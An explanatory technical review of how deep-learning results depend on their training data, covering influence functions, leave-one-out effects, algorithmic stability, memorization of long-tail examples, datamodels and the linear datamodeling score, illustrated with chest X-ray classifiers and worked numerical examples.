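# Verifying deep-learning models through their data: which training data matter and how far results depend on them

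## What it means for a model to depend on its data

A deep-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Different examples would have produced a different model, and perhaps a different answer for the same input. In ordinary software an engineer writes the rules and a tester can check the code against them, but nobody writes the rules of a learned model. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, therefore argue in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the data need testing along with the software. They divide the testing of data into two questions, "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?"

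In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, for example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built classifiers that score chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Their 158,323 images came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

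The classifier is a neural network, in effect a long formula with about seven million adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, a training program runs a small batch of labelled X-rays through the network, computes a loss (a measure of how wrong the scores are), shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Training stops when performance on a separate set of images no longer improves, after which the parameters stay fixed. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, a third group of images that played no part in training.

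### From data weights to one output

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write this process as a chain of functions. Each training example *i* gets a data weight *wᵢ*, which multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is normal, 0 leaves the example out, and 0.5 makes it count half. The learning algorithm *A* takes the whole list of weights, *w*, and returns the trained parameters, *A(w)*. It covers everything else about training: the network's design, the optimizer, the settings and the random choices. A measurement *φ* then reduces the trained model to one number, such as the pneumonia score for one patient's X-ray. The chain from start to finish is the model output function:

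*f(w) = φ(A(w))*

For one model in the pneumonia study, *f* is simple enough to work out by hand. As a yardstick, Zech and colleagues made a model that ignored the image altogether and scored each X-ray by how common pneumonia was among the training images from the same hospital. With *yᵢ* = 1 for a training image with pneumonia and 0 for one without, the score for a hospital's patients is

*f(w) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ*

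In an invented example, a hospital has ten training images, four of them with pneumonia. The model's score is the share with pneumonia, 4/10 or 0.4. Removing one pneumonia image lowers the score to 3/9, about 0.33. Halving that image's weight lowers it to 3.5/9.5, about 0.37. The drop of about 0.07 from removing the image is its leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's output when one training example is removed and the model is retrained.

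A deep network has no such formula. Finding *f* at a new list of weights requires retraining the network, which is why much research goes into approximations. The best known is the influence function, the rate at which *f* changes as one weight moves slightly away from 1.

### Which examples matter, and how far the output moves

People ask two questions about *f*. A developer looking for mislabelled X-rays wants to know which examples matter most to a bad prediction. Estimating each example's contribution is called data attribution. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the classifier may care more about how much a score could change if the data were somewhat different.

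Knowing which data matter can be a poor guide to how far results depend on them, and vice versa. In the ten-image hospital, no single removal shifts the score by more than 0.07, and the four pneumonia images tie for first place. Removing all four lowers the score from 0.4 to 0, a drop well over the 0.27 that their separate effects add up to, so the ranking makes the score look more stable than it is. Conversely, a limit on how far the score can move may hold without identifying any image as responsible.

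### Three ways to change the data

The simplest way to change training data is to remove or reweight examples. Zech and colleagues came close to changing only the weighting. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which was not in the training data. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the size of its fall is uncertain, but the gap between the two AUCs is much too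 wide to be due to chance. A separate network could identify which of the two training hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the classifier was probably using the hospital as a clue to pneumonia.

Other changes alter training examples or add new ones. Some are accidental. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even where the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, and a stricter rule would have changed many labels without changing the images. When an attacker makes such changes deliberately, it is called poisoning. Additions made in good faith can also do harm. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a second hospital's chest X-rays to a first hospital's and measured accuracy separately for the diseased and healthy patients of each. Accuracy fell in the worst-off group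 in 43% of 108 settings, even though the new images came from a hospital that was also in the test set. Data weights can describe such changes if the pool of examples includes the candidates for addition, each starting at weight 0. This is difficult for poisoning because an attacker has an enormous choice of things to add, whereas a fixed training set has a finite number of subsets.

A different experiment alters the inputs to a model that has already been trained. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, classifies a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a pattern too faint for a person to see is added to it. The model's parameters never change, and the experiment does not involve *f* as defined above.

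Changing a trained model's input is easily confused with changing its training data, but the two experiments test different things. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and the network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from relied partly on that token. Painting the token out of one patient's image would show whether the trained pneumonia classifier responds to it. Painting it out of every training image and retraining would show what the learning algorithm does without that clue. The algorithm might pick up another clue, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

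### A learning algorithm and one trained model

Training a classifier twice on the same images usually produces two different classifiers, because training starts from parameters that are at least partly random and takes the images in random order. Programmers control both with a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

A model's average score often stays nearly the same when it is retrained with a different random seed, even though some of its predictions for individual patients change. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), two of four chest X-ray models had nearly the same average AUC across repeat seeds (a standard deviation of at most 0.001), and the most sensitive of the four had a standard deviation of 0.014. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 50 networks for each pairing of a medical dataset with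 a network design, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. Nearly all the networks within a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. On chest X-rays, for example, the 50 copies of one design averaged 83.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But the networks in every group disagreed on some images, from 1.2% of the images in one blood-cell group to 50% in one breast-ultrasound group.

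So the question "what would this patient's score be without Mount Sinai's images?" has two readings. One concerns the learning algorithm: the average score across many new classifiers trained without those images. The other concerns the classifier already in use: its score had the same run, with the same starting parameters and the same order, gone ahead without them. Ilyas and Engstrom show why randomness limits any prediction *f̂* of what a fresh training run will give. With *E* for the average over the random choices, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

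*E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]*

A better method can shrink the first part. The second is the spread between runs, which no knowledge of the data can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate it by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same weights on the training examples always give the same model. The answer then holds only for that run, and checking it directly means repeating the run.

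The spread between training runs can easily exceed the effect of a single example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, removed images one at a time from very small training sets, retrained from ten random starts, and tested whether each removal had an effect distinguishable from zero. For 500 photographs the average p-value was 0.69, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some removals had clear effects, but these were rare. For 150 handwritten digits, with the starting parameters fixed and only the order of the training data varying, the average was 0.025, so the result depends heavily on which random choices the experimenter lets vary. One X-ray among 100,000 would presumably matter less than one image among 500. Estimates of these effects are unstable too. *f-INE* (2025) reports a training example that got a high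 influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late.

An average over training runs, even a correct one, doesn't show how much the runs vary. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of models that the dataset determines. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal shifted the average output only modestly but sharply widened the spread. Removing an X-ray with that kind of effect would change a patient's average score little, but the score from any single run would depend far more on the seed.

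### Average case and worst case, estimate and proof

Suppose the ten-image hospital loses two of its images. Averaged over all possible pairs, the score stays at 0.4, but if both lost images show pneumonia, it falls to 2/8, or 0.25. The average is the right figure for a random loss, such as a damaged disk, but not for an attacker who picks the images or a gap that follows a pattern, such as a missing ward where most patients had pneumonia. Much of the evidence on attribution is also an average. The linear datamodeling score, a common measure, tests how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. A method could do well on it while missing the one group of images whose removal would change a diagnosis.

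The figure of 0.25 is also a proven lower bound on the score after any two images are removed, because the score falls most when both show pneumonia. If the hospital flags every patient who scores above 0.2, removing two images cannot cancel a flag.

An estimate instead extrapolates from how fast the score changes. Near full weight, the score falls by 0.06 per unit of weight taken from a pneumonia image. Extending that straight line to three removals predicts a score of 0.22, still above the threshold. The true score is 1/7, about 0.14, so the flag is gone. The estimate was nearly right for one image and wrong for three, and the calculation does not reveal the error. For models with a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, such estimates have guarantees of correctness. Ilyas and Engstrom note that the usual approximations lose those guarantees in deep learning. A proof is also limited,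 because it covers only the changes and the training procedure it specifies. Here, the proof that two removals are safe does not cover three.

### Why test accuracy does not settle it

If the measured output is test accuracy, a test result is the value of *f* at the point where every weight is 1, and it gives no information about the value elsewhere. Even at that point, the result can be misleading. The classifier that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 in Indiana. A baseline model that did not use the image reached 0.861 on the combined set, so much of the classifier's 0.931 may reflect the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals.

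Test sets usually come from the same sources as the training data, and results are reported as averages. Compton and colleagues looked at the worst-performing group because overall accuracy can stay high while a model fails on one group. Differences between random seeds can also go unnoticed. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, the scores of a classifier for diabetic eye disease trained with four seeds varied little on images from the home dataset (mean 0.882, standard deviation 0.009) but more on an outside dataset (mean 0.410, standard deviation 0.057). Statistical guarantees about new data exist, but the National Academies point out that they rest on assumptions that are violated in practice.

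Nobody can retrain a network for every possible change to its data, so the evidence comes in several forms. Theorists derive *f*, or limits on it, for models simple enough to analyse. Experimenters measure it by retraining at chosen weights, and gradient-based methods estimate it without retraining. Some researchers cut the training set down to a subset that is still enough for a stated accuracy. Others search for the smallest change that overturns a result, or try to prove that no change within a stated limit can do so. Testers alter the inputs of finished models. For large language models, where retraining is especially expensive, researchers also look for links between a model's outputs and its training documents. An estimate that is good enough for a developer cleaning up labels may be of little use to regulators and safety engineers, who have their own requirements.

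## What theory says about the effect of one example

For some models, we can find the effect of one training example without retraining. If training reaches the minimum of a convex loss, we can use calculus to derive a formula for the influence function that requires only the training data and the trained model.

### Deriving the influence function

Let *L(z, θ)* be the loss on a training example *z* of a model with parameters *θ*. Training picks the parameters *θ̂* that minimize *R(θ)*, the average loss over all *n* examples. Now give one example a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimizes

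*R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)*

and lands on new parameters *θ̂(ε)*. In terms of data weights, the example's weight rises from 1 to 1 + *nε*, so setting *ε* = −1/*n* removes it.

At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, lists the slope for each parameter, so for every small *ε*

*∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0*

Differentiating this condition with respect to *ε*, and then setting *ε* to 0, gives

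*H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0*

*H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *R*. It records how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves, in other words how sharply the valley curves. Solving for the rate of change gives the influence function for the parameters:

*dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)*

The gradient *∇L(z, θ̂)* points in the direction that raises the example's loss fastest. The minus sign reverses it, because giving an example more weight makes the model fit it better. A badly fitted example usually has a large gradient, so it moves the parameters more. The inverse Hessian *H⁻¹* divides this effect by the curvature of the loss. The parameters move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them there would quickly worsen the fit to the other examples.

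Multiplying the rate by −1/*n* estimates the effect of removing the example. For a measured output *φ*, such as the loss on one test image, the chain rule gives the rate *−∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)*, where ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Statisticians worked with this formula long before deep learning. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace it to a 1974 paper by Frank Hampel, a founder of robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed it into a way of finding the observations on which a regression depends most. Their datasets were tiny, and in one case they fitted 10 parameters to 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern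 machine learning. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it got wrong. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, they retrained the model without that training image. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

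### Where the estimate falls short

A regression on four points shows when the match fails. The model is the line *y = θx*, the points are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 8), and the loss is half the squared error. The best slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x²*, or 46/30 = 1.533. Without (4, 8), the other three points lie exactly on a line of slope 1, so the true leave-one-out effect on the slope is −0.533.

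The gradient at (4, 8) is *x(θx − y)* = 4 × (6.133 − 8) = −7.467, and the Hessian is the average of *x²*, or 7.5. The influence function is 7.467/7.5 = 0.996. Multiplying this by −1/4 gives a predicted change of −0.249, which is less than half the true change.

| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated change in slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.033 | +0.0178 | +0.0184 |
| (2, 2) | 0.133 | +0.071 | +0.082 |
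| (3, 3) | 0.300 | +0.160 | +0.229 |
| (4, 8) | 0.533 | −0.249 | −0.533 |

The estimate is wrong because it uses the curvature from before the point was removed. It divides the gradient of −7.467 by 30, the sum of *x²* over all four points. Removing (4, 8) reduces that sum by 16, and dividing by the remaining 14 gives the true effect, −0.533. A point's leverage, *h*, is its share of the curvature, here 16/30. In linear regression, the true effect equals the estimate times 1/(1 − *h*), so the estimate is too small by a fraction *h* of the true effect, which is 3% for (1, 1) and 53% for (4, 8).

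A point that already lies on the fitted line has no effect, however high its leverage. A high-leverage point that fits badly has a large effect, and the formula misses much of it. In this regression the estimate is least accurate for the most influential point. It still ranks the four points correctly, so someone looking for a suspicious example would check (4, 8) first. But anyone who used it to conclude that no single removal could push the slope below 1.28 would be wrong.

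Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same pattern at a larger scale. They trained logistic regressions on images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and retrained. Influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal. The error grew when there were fewer examples per parameter. It shrank under strong regularization, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature which doesn't depend on the training examples. Koh and Liang's test on digits favoured accurate estimates because it had seven examples for every parameter.

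Rubinstein and Hopkins propose multiplying each estimate by its own 1/(1 − *h*), with a version of leverage suited to the model, and adding up the results when removing a group. This correction restored most of the lost accuracy in their experiments. They prove that it works for groups when different examples supply curvature in mostly different directions. The four-point regression has only one direction, so the correction is incomplete there. Removing (3, 3) and (4, 8) together changes the slope by −0.533, while the plain estimates add up to −0.089 and the corrected ones to −0.305.

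Examples with few others like them tend to have high leverage. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a logistic regression that predicted hospital readmission, trained on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the estimated influence of each of the four remaining training children was 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. The estimates probably understated the children's effect, because so few other patients helped to determine that coefficient.

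### Uniform stability

An influence function describes one example in one dataset. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, worked on the opposite problem, a limit that holds for every example and every dataset at once. Write *A(S)* for the model that the learning algorithm produces from training set *S*. The algorithm has uniform stability *s* if, for any two training sets *S* and *S′* that differ in one example, and for any input *z*,

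*E[L(z, A(S)) − L(z, A(S′))] ≤ s*

where *E* is again the average over the random choices in training. The definition swaps an example for another instead of removing it. If *k* examples change, swapping them one by one shows that the average loss moves by at most *ks*.

Low sensitivity of this kind limits overfitting. Suppose a training X-ray is swapped for a new one from the same source. A model trained on the changed set has seen the new X-ray, so its loss there is, on average, an ordinary training loss, while the original model has not seen it, so its loss there is an ordinary test loss. Because the training method is stable, the two losses differ by at most *s*. The generalization gap, the difference between average training loss and average loss on new data, is therefore also at most *s*.

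For a convex loss with a regularization penalty of strength *λ*, the university course text *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* gives the sensitivity as *s = C²/(λn)*, where *C* is a constant and *n* is the number of training examples. Doubling the data or the penalty therefore halves the sensitivity. The text credits Bousquet and Elisseeff with the proof.

The swap argument bounds the average gap over many training sets, but a developer has only one. The course text also gives a much weaker bound that holds with high probability for a single set. With 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and *s* = 0.01, the expected gap is at most 0.01, but the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 2.5, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) later gave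 a tighter high-probability bound.

Those early results concerned the exact minimum of a loss, which deep-learning practice rarely reaches. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analysed the training procedure instead: stochastic gradient descent, the usual training in small steps, here with one random example at each step. Hardt and colleagues imagine two runs side by side, with the same starting point and the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one example. At each step there is a 1 in *n* chance that the runs draw the example that differs. That step can push them apart by at most 2*αG*, where *α* is the step size and *G* the largest possible gradient. On every other step both runs use the same example, and if the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, such a step never widens the distance. Adding up over *T* steps gives

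*s ≤ (2G²/n) × (sum of the step sizes)*

With *G* = 1, 10,000 examples and a constant step of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 after ten passes through the data and 0.4 after twenty. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount *m* everywhere, each shared step brings the runs closer together. The bound then stays at 2*G²*/(*mn*) however long training lasts.

Without convexity, even a step on an example both runs share can drive them apart. Hardt and colleagues still get a bound, because a run usually takes many steps before it first meets the example that differs. If the step size shrinks at least as fast as *c/t* at step *t*, each step barely moves the parameters by then. The bound grows roughly as *T^(bc/(bc+1))/n*, where *b* limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. When *bc* = 1, quadrupling the number of steps doubles the bound.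 Ordinary gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the runs can differ from the first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses. They also left open the effect of momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses that question.

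Their experiments suggest that the theory gets the direction of the effect right, but that its bounds on the size are far too loose. They trained pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets that differed in one image. The distance between their parameters grew more slowly than the number of steps, although the theory allows exponential growth at the constant step sizes they used. This distance also tended to rise and fall with the generalization gap, and halving the step size roughly halved that gap.

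### Why accuracy can require sensitivity

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A classifier that gives every X-ray the same score, whatever its training data, has *s* = 0 but is useless. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many natural kinds of data, an accurate learning algorithm must be sensitive to some individual examples.

His argument starts from the long tail. A category such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations (species, viewpoints, backgrounds), a few common and most rare. Many subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set of *n* examples. Suppose a single training X-ray shows an unusual form of pneumonia that can't be inferred from the other images. Learning that image's label helps with future patients if about one patient in *n* has this form, but gains almost nothing if the form hardly ever recurs. The algorithm can't tell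 from one image which is the case, so it must learn the labels of both kinds or lose the useful ones.

Feldman defines the memorization of example *i*, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, as

*mem(i) = Pr[model trained with i predicts yᵢ on xᵢ] − Pr[model trained without i predicts yᵢ on xᵢ]*

An example's memorization score is the leave-one-out effect of that example on the model's prediction for it. The review *SoK* (2023) calls this self-influence. Its average over examples and training sets equals test error minus training error, apart from the negligible effect of training on one fewer example. A network that correctly classifies all its training images and 80% of new ones therefore has an average memorization score of about 0.2.

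His main theorem puts a price on leaving one-off examples unlearned:

*error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)*

The price *τ* is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. If *α* stands for a subpopulation's frequency and *E* averages over the possible frequencies,

*τ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]*

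Feldman calculates this effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the *k*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and failing to fit one of them adds about 0.47/*n* to the expected error, where *n* is the number of examples. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples, because when an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the best available guess, even though it may be wrong.

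Capping sensitivity therefore reduces accuracy. An algorithm whose predictions have uniform stability *s* cannot give any example a memorization score above *s*. Differential privacy, a formal limit on what training can reveal about one person's data, reduces accuracy in a similar way. In another of Feldman's calculations, with ten classes, 5,000 subpopulations and a cap of 0.5, the best possible error with 50,000 training examples is 1.8%, and the cap adds 1.5 points. With 10,000 examples, the best possible error is 11.3%, and the cap adds 3.5 points. If one dataset combines a large group like the first with a small group like the second, the same cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the small group.

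The two theories conflict for networks that fit every training label, as many do even when the labels are random. Changing one label changes such a network's prediction for that example, so no small *s* can hold for every dataset. The bound of Hardt and colleagues can therefore be small only if training stops before the network can fit an arbitrary label. Feldman notes that networks that fit every label may still be stable on average.

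Feldman's theorem is more certain than its application to real networks. It assumes that learning one example's label carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. He proves this for certain linear classifiers with many more parameters than examples, but for deep networks he argues from their resemblance to simpler methods. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether such theoretical settings generalize to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) supports Feldman, arguing that memorized rare examples can help a model with new combinations of features. The direct test is to remove memorized examples and retrain the model.

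### Assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation of the influence function relied on the loss being convex, which guarantees a single valley, but a deep network's loss has many. Retraining without one example may end in a different valley, and the slope and curvature at the old parameters give little information about where that valley is.

The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Developers often stop earlier, as Zech and colleagues did with their pneumonia classifier. If training had continued, the parameters would have kept changing even on the same data, and the formula has no term for that change.

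The last step divided by the Hessian, which requires the Hessian to have an inverse. Suppose the four-point regression had two parameters, *y = (a + b)x*. Any pair with *a + b* = 1.533 fits equally well, so the loss is flat along that line and the Hessian has no inverse. Networks with more parameters than training examples usually have many directions in which the loss is flat or nearly flat. If training stopped early, the loss may even curve downward in some of these directions, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way along them.

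Koh and Liang's remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. They tried it on a small network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged, and predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86. But they measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing to train from the existing parameters. That kept the network near the same valley of the loss, so the result is weak evidence about retraining from scratch.

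The non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues needs none of these three assumptions, only gradients of limited size that change gradually and step sizes that shrink quickly. It gives a ceiling for all examples but doesn't estimate the effect of any particular one. The influence function also still exists for a deep network, even where the formula fails, if small changes in the data weights lead to gradual changes in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training routines are not smooth in this sense, and that for those routines no method that simply adds up the effects of single examples can predict well.

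## Experiments that remove data and train again

Retraining without an example directly measures its leave-one-out effect, for any loss and any stopping point, so researchers judge faster methods against retraining. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, most of the work in designing these experiments goes into using each trained model to estimate many effects.

### Training on random subsets

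*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tests Feldman's long-tail theory on real image classifiers. The test requires a memorization score for every training image, and each score is the difference between two probabilities. Estimating a probability with a standard deviation of *σ* takes on the order of 1/*σ*² training runs. Removing images one at a time means repeating those runs for each of the *n* images. With *n* = 50,000 and *σ* = 0.1, this takes about five million runs.

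Feldman and Zhang removed many images at once instead. They trained many networks, each on a different random 70% of the training set, and recorded which images each network classified correctly. Any given image was in about 70% of the subsets. Its memorization score is the share of models trained with the image that classify it correctly, minus the same share for models trained without it. The rest of the training set also differs between models, but at random, so those differences average out.

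Since every model counts towards every image's score, the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. According to their error bound, the typical error of a score is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.05 with 2,000. But the score now measures the effect of adding an image to a random 70% of the data, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the full set.

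### What image classifiers memorize

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more, and many of these were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Even so, retraining without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, more than the 2.6 points lost when the same number of random images were removed.

The theory also predicts that a single memorized training image will help a model classify particular test images from the same rare subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and its inclusion in training raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired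 with only one training image.

They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained. Averaged over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. These were new training runs, so chance errors in the original search's estimates cannot explain the drop.

This is good evidence for Feldman's account, although the largest influences reflect how people collected the images more than they reflect rare subpopulations. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same series. But over 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking images from different sets of photographs. The list of pairs also varies somewhat between runs. When Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 search twice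 with 2,000 models each time, about 82% of the pairs in each list appeared in the other.

A faster method is to train the full network once and then retrain only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. It missed the others because most of the memorization happens in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every image.

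### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used the same kind of experiment to predict outputs. A datamodel is a simple formula that takes a list of which training examples are present and predicts what a network trained on them will do with one chosen input. Ilyas and colleagues used a linear formula:

*g(S′) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢxᵢ*

Here *S′* is a subset of the training set, *xᵢ* is 1 if example *i* is in the subset and 0 if not, and *θᵢ* is the estimated contribution of that example. For a training set of 50,000 images, each test image has its own 50,000 coefficients.

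To fit them, Ilyas and colleagues drew *m* random subsets, trained a network on each, and recorded its output *yⱼ* on the test image. The output was the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A margin registers how close a decision was, which a record of right and wrong answers does not. They then chose the coefficients that minimize

*(1/m) Σⱼ (g(Sⱼ) − yⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|*

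The first term is ordinary least-squares regression, with each subset as a data point. The second is a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the training set. They set the penalty's strength *λ* separately for each test image, using trained networks held out for this purpose. A fit to 300,000 networks with no penalty predicted the results of training on new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

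Ilyas and colleagues trained the 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained another 150,000 on halves of Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite images. Including the networks for other subset sizes, they trained about four million in total. They used the same networks for every test image, so they only had to repeat the regression.

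On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset. That figure pools many test images, and some of the agreement must come from easy images having large margins whatever the subset. But Ilyas and colleagues also show a strong linear relationship within single test images. They then removed between 10 and 1,280 training images chosen for their apparent importance to a test image. Predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images.

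Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to find a fault in the data. They showed annotators each CIFAR-10 test image with the ten training images that had the largest coefficients for it. For roughly 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that at least one of the ten came from the same scene as the test image, so accuracy on those test images is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

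It remains unclear why a linear formula works so well for a deep network. Ilyas and colleagues write that they have very little justification for using one beyond the results.

If infinitely many models were each trained on a random half of the data, Feldman and Zhang's scores would be proportional to the coefficients of an unpenalized datamodel fitted to whether each model answered correctly. In practice, penalized datamodels predicted model outputs much better than the scores did.

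### The linear datamodeling score

Any attribution method that gives each training example a number can be tested in the same way. The sum of the numbers for a subset's examples is a prediction of the output of a model trained on that subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced along with a fast attribution method, compares these predictions with the outputs of retrained models. As *dattri* (2024) defines it, the score for one test example is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets. The method's score is the average over test examples.

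Suppose a method assigns four training X-rays the scores A = 3, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −2 for their effect on one patient's output. Someone then trains a model on each of four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, D | −1 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

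With *k* subsets and rank differences *d*, and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

*1 − 6 Σd² / (k(k² − 1))*

Here the squared differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The LDS depends only on the order in which a method ranks the subsets. Multiplying the method's four scores by ten makes the predicted differences between subsets ten times as large but leaves the LDS at 0.8. A high LDS therefore shows that a method ranks subsets well by their outputs, but not whether it predicts the size of an effect accurately.

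The score also depends on how many models the experimenter trains on each subset. If a different seed can move an output by 0.4, another training run might put A and B ahead of A and C, and the same method would score 1. *TRAK* reports lower scores when the reference outputs came from one model per subset than when they were averaged over five. A method with an LDS of 0.5 in one study therefore isn't necessarily worse than one with 0.6 in another.

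### How many times to retrain

Ilyas and Engstrom showed that the error in predicting a single new run splits into a part that a better method can reduce and a part that comes from training randomness. The predictions of datamodels have a correlation above 0.99 with averages of 100 networks, in which most of the randomness has cancelled out. The prediction for any one of those networks would be off by some amount, and a perfect datamodel would be off by just as much on average. Ilyas and colleagues estimated this minimum error from the spread among networks and compared their fits with it, since a comparison with zero error would count noise against the method.

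Repetition can therefore pin down an average effect even though it cannot make a single run predictable. Suppose a patient's score varies between seeds with standard deviation *s*, and removing one X-ray shifts the average score by *d*. The difference between two averages of *R* runs each has a standard error of *s*√(2/*R*). Making the effect twice its standard error takes

*R = 8s²/d²*

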